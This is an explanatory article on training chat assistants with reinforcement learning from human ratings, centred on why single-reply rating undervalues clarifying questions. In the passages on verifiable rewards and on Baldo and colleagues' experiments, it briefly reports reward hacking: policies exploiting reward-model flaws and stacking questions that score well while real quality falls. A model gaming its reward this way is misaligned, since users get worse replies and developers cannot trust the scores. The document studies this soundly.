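# Limits of training dialogue assistants by reinforcement learning on human ratings: short-sightedness, sparse feedback and unreliable reward models

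## How chatbots are trained on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers show people two or more candidate replies to the same message, record which they prefer, and train a second model to predict those preferences. The developers then adjust the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. OpenAI, Anthropic and many other companies have used RLHF, together with other methods, to turn text predictors into chat assistants.

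The method has three weaknesses that matter most in conversation, each caused by a particular step in the procedure. Training usually scores each reply separately, so a question to the user that would help two messages later may score lower than a quick answer. When people rate a whole conversation instead, one score covers many replies, and it is hard to tell which replies raised or lowered it. The reward model, which predicts human ratings, also becomes unreliable on prompts, replies and people unlike those in its training data.

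### The steps in order

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it used more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. The resulting model continues text fluently but may not do what somebody asks. For example, it may well continue a request for a letter with a list of further requests.

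In the next step, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from example answers. For InstructGPT, an early family of OpenAI models that follow instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate those answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The data set covered about 13,000 prompts. The examples for ChatGPT now come from both humans and existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

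Writing good answers is slow, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. So the third step collects *ratings*, which are human judgements of replies. Ouyang and colleagues had their models produce several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts and had the contractors rank them. In the fourth step, they used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number that is higher for replies the contractors are more likely to prefer.

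The fifth step is reinforcement learning. The training program draws a prompt, the language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable. At this stage researchers call the language model the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the *reference model*, which is the model as it was before this step. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels. The reward model is useful because it can score any number of new replies, given enough computing, whereas a person would have to read every one.

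The contractors preferred replies from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### What a rater sees

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected human ratings of dialogue. A crowdworker types a message asking for help with any text-based task, and two candidate replies appear. The worker picks the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continues, with a new pair of replies at each of the assistant's turns (a *turn* is one message from either party). A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The worker makes each choice after seeing only the conversation so far and the two replies,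 before knowing what either reply would lead to.

The interface also let workers indicate how strongly they preferred one reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so the training data recorded which reply workers preferred but not how strongly.

Suppose a user types only "Write a letter to my landlord," and that 60% of people who send this message want repairs while 40% want to end the lease. The message doesn't show which this user wants. The assistant could write a letter requesting repairs, write one ending the lease, or ask what the letter is for.

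It matters whether the person rating these replies also wrote the prompt. In Anthropic's set-up, the rater wrote the message and knows its purpose. OpenAI's contractors often rated replies to prompts written by customers. Their instructions were to infer the customer's intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor's reading could differ from what the customer meant. A contractor given the landlord request has to guess its intent or skip it, and skipping removes from the data the kind of prompt for which a clarifying question might have been the best reply.

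Raters also disagree with one another. Pairs of OpenAI's contractors chose the same reply about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues also doubted that the workers checked many facts, since the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

### Turning choices into scores

To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the reward model's scores of replies A and B to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then the logistic function of the difference between them:

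$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the repairs letter scores 1.4 and the letter ending the lease scores 1.0, the difference is 0.4, and the formula predicts that $1/(1 + e^{-0.4})$, or about 60%, of raters will choose the repairs letter. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The Elo ratings of chess players work the same way, and Bai and colleagues convert between the two scales at about 174 Elo points for each point of score.

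The reward model is fitted to the raters' choices. For each pair, the training program uses the formula to compute the probability of the rater's choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. With the scores above, the error is 0.51 if the rater picked the repairs letter and 0.91 if the rater picked the other one. The program reduces the average error by making small adjustments to the network, repeated over the whole data set. If 60% of raters choose the repairs letter, the average error is lowest when that letter scores about 0.4 higher than the other. Rankings can be used in the same way, because each one breaks up into pairs. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine replies at a time, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs.

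The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both letters' scores leaves it unchanged. A score of 1.4 therefore means nothing on its own, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The difference reflects how reliably raters choose one reply over another, which can differ from how much better that reply is. The gap between the two landlord letters would be 0.4 whether the users who wanted to end the lease found the repairs letter slightly worse or completely useless.

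Bai and colleagues compared reward models' predicted win rates with the actual rates at different score gaps, using replies that resembled the training data. Models trained only on helpfulness ratings were very well calibrated, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were slightly underconfident. Reinforcement learning, however, can move the policy towards replies unlike that data, which the comparison did not cover.

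### Two meanings of "critic"

Researchers use the word "critic" for two different models. Some call the reward model a preference critic because it grades finished replies. In older reinforcement learning terminology, the critic is the *value function*, which predicts the reward still to come from a given point. When a chatbot is halfway through writing a letter to a landlord, the reward model has no finished reply to grade. The value function estimates the finished letter's score from the text so far, and the training algorithm uses that estimate to calculate whether the words that follow turned out better or worse than expected.

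The two models also learn from different data. Developers fit the reward model to human choices. They fit the value function to the rewards that the policy collects and keep updating it as the policy changes. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Ouyang and colleagues started their value function as a copy of their reward model.

StepFun, another Chinese company, describes a system with both in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). When a reply reaches the length limit before it is complete, the training program also uses the value function's estimate in place of the missing reward, because a reward of zero would treat an unfinished answer as a wrong one.

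### One reply at a time, or a whole conversation

Ouyang and colleagues trained their policy as a *contextual bandit*, in which each episode consists of a prompt (the context), one reply from the policy and a reward for that reply. The prompt may contain a long conversation, so the policy can take account of everything the user has written so far, but nothing that happens after the reply affects its reward.

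The alternative is to treat the conversation as a *Markov decision process*, a sequence of decisions in which each one changes the situation for the next. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) apply this to dialogue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. The state is the whole conversation so far, and the action is the assistant's next reply. The user then responds, and the extended conversation becomes the new state. They model the user's response as a random draw because the assistant does not control it. For example, if the assistant asks what the landlord letter is for, the user might answer "repairs" with a probability of 60% and "end the lease" with a probability of 40%. The assistant can then write the letter for the purpose the user gave.

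In this framework the *return* is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode, and the *horizon* is how far ahead the consequences of a reply count. Suppose that the question scores 0.5 and the letter after it scores 2. The return from the question onwards is 2.5. Training with a horizon of one reply credits the question with 0.5 and ignores the rest, while a horizon of two credits it with the full 2.5. A bandit is simply the case where the horizon is one. (Adding up scores like this presumes that they are comparable from one turn to the next, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not guarantee, since it fixes only differences between replies to the same prompt.)

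Shani and colleagues avoid that difficulty by asking for a preference between two complete conversations. They give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price. The opening may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale, even though it looks like a mistake when judged alone.

Published descriptions can make training look more far-sighted than it is. Bai and colleagues call each reply a timestep and a full conversation a trajectory, which sounds like the sequential view. But in the procedure they list, the policy writes one reply to a prompt from the data set, and that reply is then scored. Papers on reasoning models can also mislead, because they often describe very long horizons but count them in tokens. *Step 3.5 Flash* defines each action as a single token and allows sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. If the episode ends with the reply, a policy with a horizon that long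 can still be short-sighted about the conversation.

RLHF started out with multi-step episodes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned from their choices, and the policy learned to maximise the sum of predicted rewards over many steps. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward formula by hand. Other researchers then applied the method to text, notably to summarisation, where one prompt gets one reply. In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the broad mix of requests from OpenAI's customers. A month later Bai and colleagues published their work on open-ended dialogue. They collected a rating at each of the assistant's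 turns and, in the last phase, new ratings of retrained models roughly every week.

### Ratings among other rewards in 2026

Developers have since come to rely less on human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a general move to *verifiable rewards*, which a program computes by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. Developers can train with these rewards for much longer before the policy starts to exploit flaws in them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls such rewards the dominant approach for mathematical and logical reasoning.

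No program can check a landlord letter in that way. For open-ended tasks, developers use either a reward model trained on preferences or a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria that a language model applies to the reply and combines into a score. A drawback of rubrics, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, is that training then depends heavily on the quality of the judging model.

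In practice, rubric-based judging and training on human preferences overlap. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the policy itself, which judges replies using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improved the policy's judging and writing together. DeepSeek reports that this still needed human annotations, but only a small, varied set. StepFun kept more of the conventional design. Its reward model learns from preference pairs and reasons in text about whether a reply is better than a fixed reference reply, and its confidence becomes a Bradley–Terry win rate. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them by having them predict which of two replies a preference data set marks as better.

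Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models are still worth having, because a rubric rewards only what its writers included, while people's choices can reflect qualities that are hard to list. They have a stake in this argument, since their proposed method is meant to repair preference models, and their own experiments show replies getting worse under prolonged training on such a model alone. Still, the argument fits conversation fairly well, since much of what makes a reply good depends on the person and the moment. In 2025, OpenAI listed several considerations behind its reward signals for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

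## How a training update favours highly scored replies

The reinforcement learning step consists of many small updates, and each one makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the policy has only three possible replies to the landlord request. It has a 0.6 probability of writing a letter requesting repairs, a 0.3 probability of writing a hedged letter that mentions both repairs and the end of the lease, and a 0.1 probability of asking what the letter is for. The reward model scores these replies 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0. The scores are hypothetical, though a low score for the question is plausible when raters cannot see what it would lead to.

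### One update

Suppose the program samples eight replies and gets five repairs letters, two hedged letters and one question. Their average score, 0.75, is the *baseline*. The *advantage* of a reply is its score minus the baseline, which is +0.25 for a repairs letter, −0.25 for a hedged letter and −0.75 for the question. The program raises the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of replies with a positive advantage and lowers it for replies with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage.

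The rule behind this is the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $J$ is the policy's average score, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $A$ is the advantage. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes that reply more likely. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over replies that the policy itself writes.

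Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the gradient of the average score. The average score is the sum, over all possible replies, of each reply's probability times its score. Changing the parameters alters the probabilities but not the scores, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the average score is therefore also an average over the policy's replies, so a program can estimate it from a sample. The derivation doesn't require a formula for the scorer, so the score could come from a reward model, a test of computer code or a person's verdict on an hour of conversation.

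Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. The average stays the same because probabilities must sum to one, so a push on every reply at once cancels out. Without a baseline, the program would push the hedged letter up by 0.5 each time it appeared, and only the larger pushes on the repairs letter, over many samples, would correct for this. The baseline also cancels the reward model's arbitrary zero point, because adding a constant to every score raises the baseline by the same amount.

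For a toy policy with one adjustable number per reply, a step of size 1 on these eight samples changes the probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 65.3%, 26.2% and 8.5%. In a real language model, the replies share billions of parameters, so an update also alters replies to other prompts.

### PPO, GRPO and the choice of baseline

Early RLHF systems mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Its baseline comes from the value function, which makes a new estimate at each token, so tokens in the same reply can have different advantages. PPO also limits how much the policy changes on one batch of samples. With a limit of 20%, for example, a sample stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that token is 20% more likely than when it was generated.

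Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function, which saves the memory that a second large network would need. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, as in the landlord example. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which would turn the landlord advantages into about 0.71, −0.71 and −2.12. The division means that a prompt whose replies get nearly equal scores can cause as large an update as one whose replies get very different scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a widely used variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division because it biases the gradient. Baldo and colleagues also leave it out.

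Researchers disagree about whether the value function is worth using. It reduces noise in the updates, but its errors bias them. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that a pretrained language model doesn't need it, and reports that REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. The choice makes little difference for the landlord question, because either baseline estimates the expected score within the training episode. If the episode ends with the reply, neither contains any information about what the user would have answered.

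### The charge for leaving the reference model

Left to maximise the score alone, the ideal policy would send the repairs letter every time. Developers therefore usually subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's replies, and it is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the replies.

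With $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that always wrote the repairs letter would earn 1.0 and pay 0.26, for a net 0.74. That is slightly worse than leaving the reference model alone, which earns 0.75 and pays nothing. The best policy lies between the two, and it has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of the numerators over all replies, makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) includes a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the objective, so $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ must have the same value for every reply. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula, and no other policy does as well.

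For the landlord request the calculation runs as follows.

| Reply | Reference probability | Score | exp(score / 0.5) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs letter | 0.6 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 0.83 |
| Hedged letter | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Clarifying question | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The update reduces how often the policy asks the question from once in ten conversations to about once in fifty. The question becomes less likely because the letters score higher, not because its own score is zero. The odds of a repairs letter against a question rise from 6 to 1 to about 44 to 1. If the letters' scores stayed the same, the question would need a score of about 0.88 to keep its 10% share.

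The result depends heavily on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 1$ the question would keep about 4.5%, and at $\beta = 0.2$ about 0.1%. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have switched the penalty off. A weaker penalty also makes more overoptimisation possible, in which the score rises while real quality falls.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a generalised form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the evidence. The paper also notes that PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective. An ideal optimiser would reach the 2%, but an actual training run may stop well short of it.

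### DPO reaches a related objective from fixed pairs

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. If the best policy follows from the scores, then a policy's probabilities also imply scores: $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The awkward $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses the difference between two scores. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), can therefore fit the policy straight to the raters' choices by minimising

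$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the reply that the rater preferred, $y_l$ the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Each step raises the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest where the policy's implied scores put the pair in the wrong order. Training needs no separate reward model and no new samples from the policy.

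DPO removes the reinforcement learning loop, but this doesn't lengthen the horizon. Suppose 73% of raters choose the repairs letter over the question, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.0. With $\beta = 0.5$, DPO then trains the model towards the same odds of 44 to 1. The dialogue experiments that Rafailov and colleagues ran were also single-turn.

### Sparrow's reward

DeepMind's Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022 that could look up evidence with Google Search, is an unusually well documented case. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, made each training episode a single statement, written in reply to an existing conversation. For a statement $s$ of $T$ tokens in context $c$, the reward was in essence

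$$R(s \mid c) = R_{\text{pref}}(s \mid c) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}(s \mid c) - \big(aT + b\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}(s)\big)$$

The first term came from models that predicted which statement raters would prefer. The second was an average over rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", each scored by a model that estimated whether Sparrow had followed it. The team rescaled these two terms so that neither would dominate. The last term subtracted a small amount $a$ per token, to encourage brevity, and a large amount $b$ for a badly formatted statement.

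Sparrow received this reward at the last token of the statement and zero at every earlier token. The episode ended with the statement, and Glaese and colleagues did not use *discounting*, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight. The return from any token was therefore equal to the final reward.

Long conversations in the training data did not change this. Sparrow also played the user, and the program added its statements to the conversation to form contexts for later episodes, up to 12 statements in all. Sparrow was therefore trained to reply late in conversations it had partly written, but the reward for a later statement did not count towards earlier ones. The program also continued a conversation only if the latest statement's reward passed a minimum, so a clarifying question with a low score might never be answered.

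Search queries raised a smaller version of the same problem, since a query is useful only for the answer it makes possible. Glaese and colleagues write that their preference model rewarded queries "myopically", and that they could in principle have included the reward of the answer that followed. Their training data reduced the problem, however. Raters had compared finished answers, and the team also trained the preference model on copies of those comparisons cut off after the query. The model therefore learned to predict from the query alone whether raters would prefer the eventual answer, which is close to what a value function does.

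One of Sparrow's 23 rules required it to stay on topic by giving relevant information "or asking clarifying questions if the user is unclear". A reward for a single statement can therefore credit a good question if its designers write that in.

### The episode boundary, not the gradient

The policy gradient is not inherently short-sighted. If the episode covers a whole conversation, the advantage of an early reply can be the return that followed it minus the return expected at that point, and the update works as before. Suppose that both landlord letters end the conversation, while the question leads to a letter for the right purpose with a score of 1.5. If the question is credited with 1.5 instead of 0.0 and nothing else changes, the closed-form solution gives the repairs letter 0.61, the hedged letter 0.11 and the question 0.28. The update now nearly triples the question's share, whereas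 with a score of 0.0 it almost eliminated it.

Shani and colleagues tested longer episodes with a policy-gradient method. They used preferences between whole conversations to train a small language model to teach a simulated student, and compared it with one trained by ordinary RLHF on single replies. The judge that labelled the single replies had instructions to consider their effect on the whole conversation. Even so, Google's Gemini Ultra, acting as the final judge, favoured the conversation-trained version 55% of the time for models with 770 million parameters and 82% for models with 3 billion. The result shows that a policy gradient can use feedback on a whole conversation, but it is weak evidence about human learners because the students and judges were all language models.

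Another variant in the same experiment kept the one-reply episode but compared two replies by continuing the conversation to its end from each, then chose between them. With a different language model as the judge, it did no better than ordinary single-reply training. Shani and colleagues suspect these comparisons go out of date as the policy changes, because they reflect how the old policy would have continued the conversation.

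GRPO can also handle several turns. In one run, Baldo and colleagues let a counselling model write up to four replies to a simulated patient, averaged the scores, and applied one advantage to every token it wrote. A weak opening reply could therefore get credit for strong later ones.

Their single-reply runs show that short-sighted training can also encourage questions. Their reward model, which they had trained on psychologists' preferences, gave high scores to certain questions, and the policy began stacking several questions together and ending replies with a choice between two options. Short-sighted training promotes whatever scores well immediately, so it gives a question no credit for the value of the answer it brings.

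### Replies the policy never writes

The program estimates the gradient from sampled replies, so a reply that the policy doesn't generate contributes nothing. Its probability can still change, because all replies share the policy's parameters and their probabilities must sum to one, but no reward can reinforce it directly. This makes an early drop in a reply's probability hard to reverse. When the landlord question appears in 10% of the policy's replies, about four in five groups of 16 replies contain it at least once. At 2%, only about one in four do. If the developers then improved the reward model so that it scored the question highly, most groups would still contain no question to reinforce.

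The closed-form solution has the same limitation in a stricter form, because it multiplies the reference probability, so a reply that starts at zero stays at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that lowering $\beta$ towards zero concentrates the policy on the best replies "among those supported by the reference". A language model gives almost every reply some tiny probability, but common sampling methods exclude the least likely tokens. Glaese and colleagues generated Sparrow's turns by *nucleus sampling*, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, here 80%. If the three landlord replies began with different words, at 60%, 30% and 10%, the first two would together pass 80% and the program would never sample the question.

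Developers can get around this by adding the missing behaviour to the training data. Supervised examples of good clarifying questions make such questions more likely in the reference model before reinforcement learning starts. DPO can also learn from questions written by a person or another model, because it can train on any preference pairs. But in the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the pairs are sampled from the reference model, so raters will rarely see a question that this model rarely produces.

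## Why rating one reply at a time undervalues questions to the user

A clarifying question helps only after the user has answered it and the assistant has used the answer to write a better response. Raters who compare single replies choose before either has happened. They can see that the question delays that response and gives the user something to do, but they have to guess at the benefit.

### What a question is worth

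The value of a question is the expected return after asking it minus the expected return from answering now. For the landlord request, count a letter for the right purpose as 1 and a letter for the wrong purpose as 0. Writing the repairs letter at once succeeds with probability 0.6. Suppose that asking first raises this probability to 0.95, since a few users will answer unclearly, and subtract 0.1 for the user's time and effort. The expected return after asking is then 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the value of the question is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25.

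Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the general version of this calculation to language models, and credit it to work in decision theory from the 1960s by Raiffa and Schlaifer and by Howard. Write $b(\theta)$ for the probability that the user has goal $\theta$, and $U(\theta,a)$ for how well action $a$ serves that goal. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

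$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

A question $q$ may bring any of several answers $y$, each of which changes the probabilities to $b_y$. With a cost $c$ for asking, its net value is

$$\sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

For the landlord request, the net value of asking is 0.95 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.25. The assistant should ask the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise answer.

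Let $p$ be the probability of the most likely reading. Answering now is worth $p$ and asking is worth 0.85, so the assistant should ask when $p$ is below 0.85. If 90% of people who sent the message wanted repairs, it should write the letter without asking. The threshold rises with the stakes. If the right letter were worth 10 and asking still subtracted 0.1, the assistant should ask whenever $p$ was below 0.94. Dong and colleagues tested a similar contrast, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess in an animal game and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis.

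Information is useful only if it could change the reply. Suppose the assistant asks how long the user has lived in the flat, and the answer moves the probability of repairs to either 55% or 65%, with equal chances. The repairs letter is still the best choice in both cases and succeeds 60% of the time on average, as before, so the user loses 0.1 without getting a better reply. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same principle to test AI agents. A solver calculates how much worse the final decision could be if a fact remained unknown, and control cases contain facts that don't change the plan.

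A language model can do a rough version of the calculation without extra training. Dong and colleagues had models estimate the probabilities, generate possible user answers to each candidate question, and ask only when the net value was positive. Across four kinds of task and a range of penalties for asking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

### How an immediate score reverses the choice

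When the rater chooses, the letter has an expected value of 0.6. The question has produced nothing yet and carries a penalty of 0.1, so a rater who counts only what has happened so far would score it at −0.1. This puts the letter ahead by 0.7, although the question is ahead by 0.25 over the whole conversation. Such a rater leaves out the expected value of the letter that would have followed the question, which is 0.95. This scoring favours the letter however vague the request is. With 20 equally likely purposes, a letter would have a 5% chance of being right and would still score higher than the question.

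Many real raters would recognise a sensible question, but Shani and colleagues argue that even a careful rater lacks the information to compare it with a direct answer. They write that the user usually needs a direct answer, but that asking may be better when the chatbot knows too little. To tell which case applies, the rater would have to see how the user reacts to the question and how the chatbot's next reply changes.

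The value of a question depends on how well the assistant uses the answer. If the assistant succeeded only 65% of the time after asking, the same question would be worth 0.55, and writing the letter immediately would be the better choice. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests how models work out what an ambiguous phrase refers to. One policy that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, against 79.2% for a policy that never asked. After the penalty for its questions, its reward was 0.486, against 0.584 for the policy that never asked.

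Foresight alone would not correct the ratings either. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages, so each knew what they wanted from the reply. A worker who wants repairs gets 1 from the repairs letter and 0.85 from the question, and should pick the letter even with perfect knowledge of what comes next. A worker who wants to end the lease gets 0 from the letter and 0.85 from the question. If 60% want repairs, their slight preference for the letter makes it win 60% of the comparisons, even though the question is worth more on average (0.85 against 0.6).

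### A chatbot that knows only part of the user's goal

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, treat the conversation as a *partially observed decision process*. The user has a goal $\theta$ and sends a message $q$ that reveals some of it. The chatbot chooses replies $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and sees the user's responses $o_1, o_2, \dots$, but never the goal itself. In slightly simplified notation, the best policy and the policy that RLHF aims for are

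$$\pi^* \approx \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[U(\theta, q, a_1, o_1, a_2, \dots)\big] \qquad \pi_{\text{RLHF}} \approx \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\text{lab}}\big[U(\theta, q, a)\big]$$

The right-hand objective covers only one reply. It also averages over the goals that raters imagine, marked "lab", which may differ from those of real users. Herlihy and colleagues add that raters who judge single replies seldom see a conversation in which a question proves useful.

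One experiment used film recommendations to test the effect of the horizon, meaning the number of replies before a conversation is scored. Each simulated user had up to four requirements and revealed some in the first message. A second language model played the user and disclosed another requirement only if the chatbot asked about it. The score was the fraction of requirements that the recommended films met. Conversations that began with a clarifying question scored zero after the first reply, because the chatbot had not yet recommended a film. After the second reply, they scored much higher than those that began with a recommendation, particularly when the first message had revealed at most one requirement.

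GPT-4, the model they tested, mostly answered directly, however vague the request. When they instructed it to ask about important factors that the user had left out, it gave better recommendations for vague requests and still answered fully specified requests directly. It was evidently able to ask useful questions but did not do so by default. A more general instruction, to consider whether it had enough information, changed little.

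That is what one would expect if training had undervalued questions, but Herlihy and colleagues only conjecture a link to human ratings, and they varied only the instructions, not the training. Vague requests seem to be common. A language-model classifier labelled more than 23% of 600 messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as lacking something essential to a good answer.

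### Rating replies after one more turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) changed the training in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They propose *double-turn preferences*, in which the rater answers the assistant's question and reads its next reply before judging. In their experiments, language models replaced the raters.

One example is the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 answered for soccer and Gemini for American football. Suppose the data set lists one answer for each sport. The labelling program creates one simulated user per listed answer, so a direct answer about soccer satisfies one user out of two. If the assistant instead asks which sport the user means, each simulated user replies, a separate model answers each of them, and both may get the answer they wanted. The program ranks the candidate replies by the fraction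 of users who end up with the answer they expected.

Averaging over users in this way also prevents a majority from outvoting a minority with more to lose. If a question and a direct answer satisfy the same fraction of users, the direct answer wins. This tie rule discourages needless questions, but it only weakly penalizes them for the effort they require of the user, because a question that satisfies even one more user still wins.

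Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach three small pretrained models to ask questions, then had each one generate six candidate questions per prompt. They trained the models with DPO on pairs of these questions. For the baseline, they chose the better question in each pair using a reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Their own method used the simulated next turn instead. They tested the models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a set of Google searches with annotated answers. Of these questions, 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 answers each on average. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses expected answers or gives wrong ones.

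| Base model | F1, single-reply labels | F1, double-turn labels | Gain on ambiguous questions | Gain on unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 28.3 | 32.8 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 30.9 | 36.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemma (7B) | 29.5 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The overall gain was about 4 to 5 points. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the single-reply labels had raised F1 by only 2.4 points for Llama 2 and 0.7 for Gemma, and had lowered it by 0.6 for Llama 3.

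The last two columns show that, for all three models, the gain was larger on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. The reverse would be expected if the better clarifying questions worked by revealing which meaning the user had in mind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the meaning is clear. Another possible explanation is that they drew out clues. The simulated user saw the expected answer before replying, and although the test discarded replies that contained it, a reply could still hint at it. The training data may have encouraged this, since only about 10% of the original training questions had more than one distinct answer. With a single simulated user there is no disagreement to resolve, so a clarifying question can be preferred only if it helps the model towards the answer.

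All the systems in the table ask a question every time. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering, and they report a 3-point gain over existing methods in the accuracy of that choice, but the detailed results are mixed. With Llama 2, the model was right about when it could safely answer directly 61.9% of the time, against 57.7% for a separate classifier and 60.1% for a prompting method. But its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, close to the 52.1% expected by chance and below the classifier's 59.0%. Zhang and colleagues reply that their model also avoids asking about ambiguous questions when it could not use the answer, which is the right choice under the value calculation. However, the selective Llama 2 model scored only 24.3 on F1, against 32.8 for the one that always asked.

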